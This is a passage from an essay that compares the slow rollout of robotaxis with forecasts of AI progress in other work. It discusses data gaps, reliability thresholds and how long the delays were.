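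By 2026 Karpathy was using self-driving mainly as a guide to robotics. In the March interview he recalled that most self-driving startups from ten years earlier had not survived, and he expected robots to need similar amounts of money and time. He thought digital work would change much sooner, because "bits are so much easier". This sensibly narrows his October 2025 argument, which stressed how much software and driving had in common.

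Patel still saw a large data gap in June 2026, but argued that it might not matter much for common office tasks. A person who had to read every public program on the internet to become a competent developer would not be worth training. A company can justify training an AI this way because it can spread the cost over billions of uses. The same reasoning applies to robotaxis in principle, except that each extra copy of the driver needs a car.

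At the end of that month, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026) offered mathematics as a guide to future AI progress in other fields, since AI had been advancing much faster in mathematics. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI. Software can check a formal proof, a failed attempt hurts nobody, and a theorem needs proving only once. Mathematics therefore probably makes other work look easier for AI than it is, whereas driving makes much of that work look harder than it is.

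Researchers in other fields still recognized the reliability problem. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap from July, argues that AI's ability to do research on its own depends less on its capability than on closing the gap between what it can propose and what people can trust. In the same month, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) listed the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure that gap included having AIs manage a real café and a shop, where they had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

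*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026) cites the failed forecasts of driverless cars by 2020 and says that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which it considers impossible with current AI components. Human drivers don't meet that standard either. At 30 miles an hour, the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used come to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 30 times the limit. Robotaxis did not have to reach 10⁻⁸ before they could carry passengers, though that rate may be right for aircraft.

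### Delayed or out of reach

A long wait for real-world skill is different from a permanent barrier, but people often use robotaxis to argue for both. In 2019 Brooks, whose forecasts of slow progress have mostly held up, argued that a human-level AI should certainly be able to drive, so a self-driving car is a lower bound on such an AI. Chris Urmson, who formerly led Google's project, was by then talking about 30 to 50 years. If Brooks is right, human-level AI can't arrive before cars that drive as widely as people do. But this doesn't show that such cars are impossible, or that AI must master driving before it transforms work that doesn't involve driving.

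LeCun's argument is also about how machines learn, not whether they can drive. In a 2022 interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said it was entirely possible that cars would reach Level 5, full self-driving everywhere, without common sense. Waymo's service in 15 metropolitan areas fits that view. Its software needed far more driving than any person gets in a lifetime, but its cars now have about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. AI can therefore drive well within a limited operating domain without being able to learn as quickly as people do.

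*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that the size of a car's computer may limit how reliable its software can become. If so, the limit is evidently high enough for a public service in Phoenix or San Francisco, but it could still be too low for driving everywhere. A better computer would raise it. Karpathy disputes that self-driving took a decade, because he says it isn't finished until people no longer need a driving licence.

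For AI timelines, the length of the delay matters more than the fact that there was a delay, and the length depends on the starting point. Waymo's public service opened ten years after Google's cars completed their ten routes. Tesla gave its first public rides without an employee on board about two years after it put a largely learned driving policy in customers' cars. The two-year figure is probably the better guide to work where general models already supply most of the perception and judgement. But Tesla had been collecting data for more than eight years before that period began, and a company in a new field may have to start without any.
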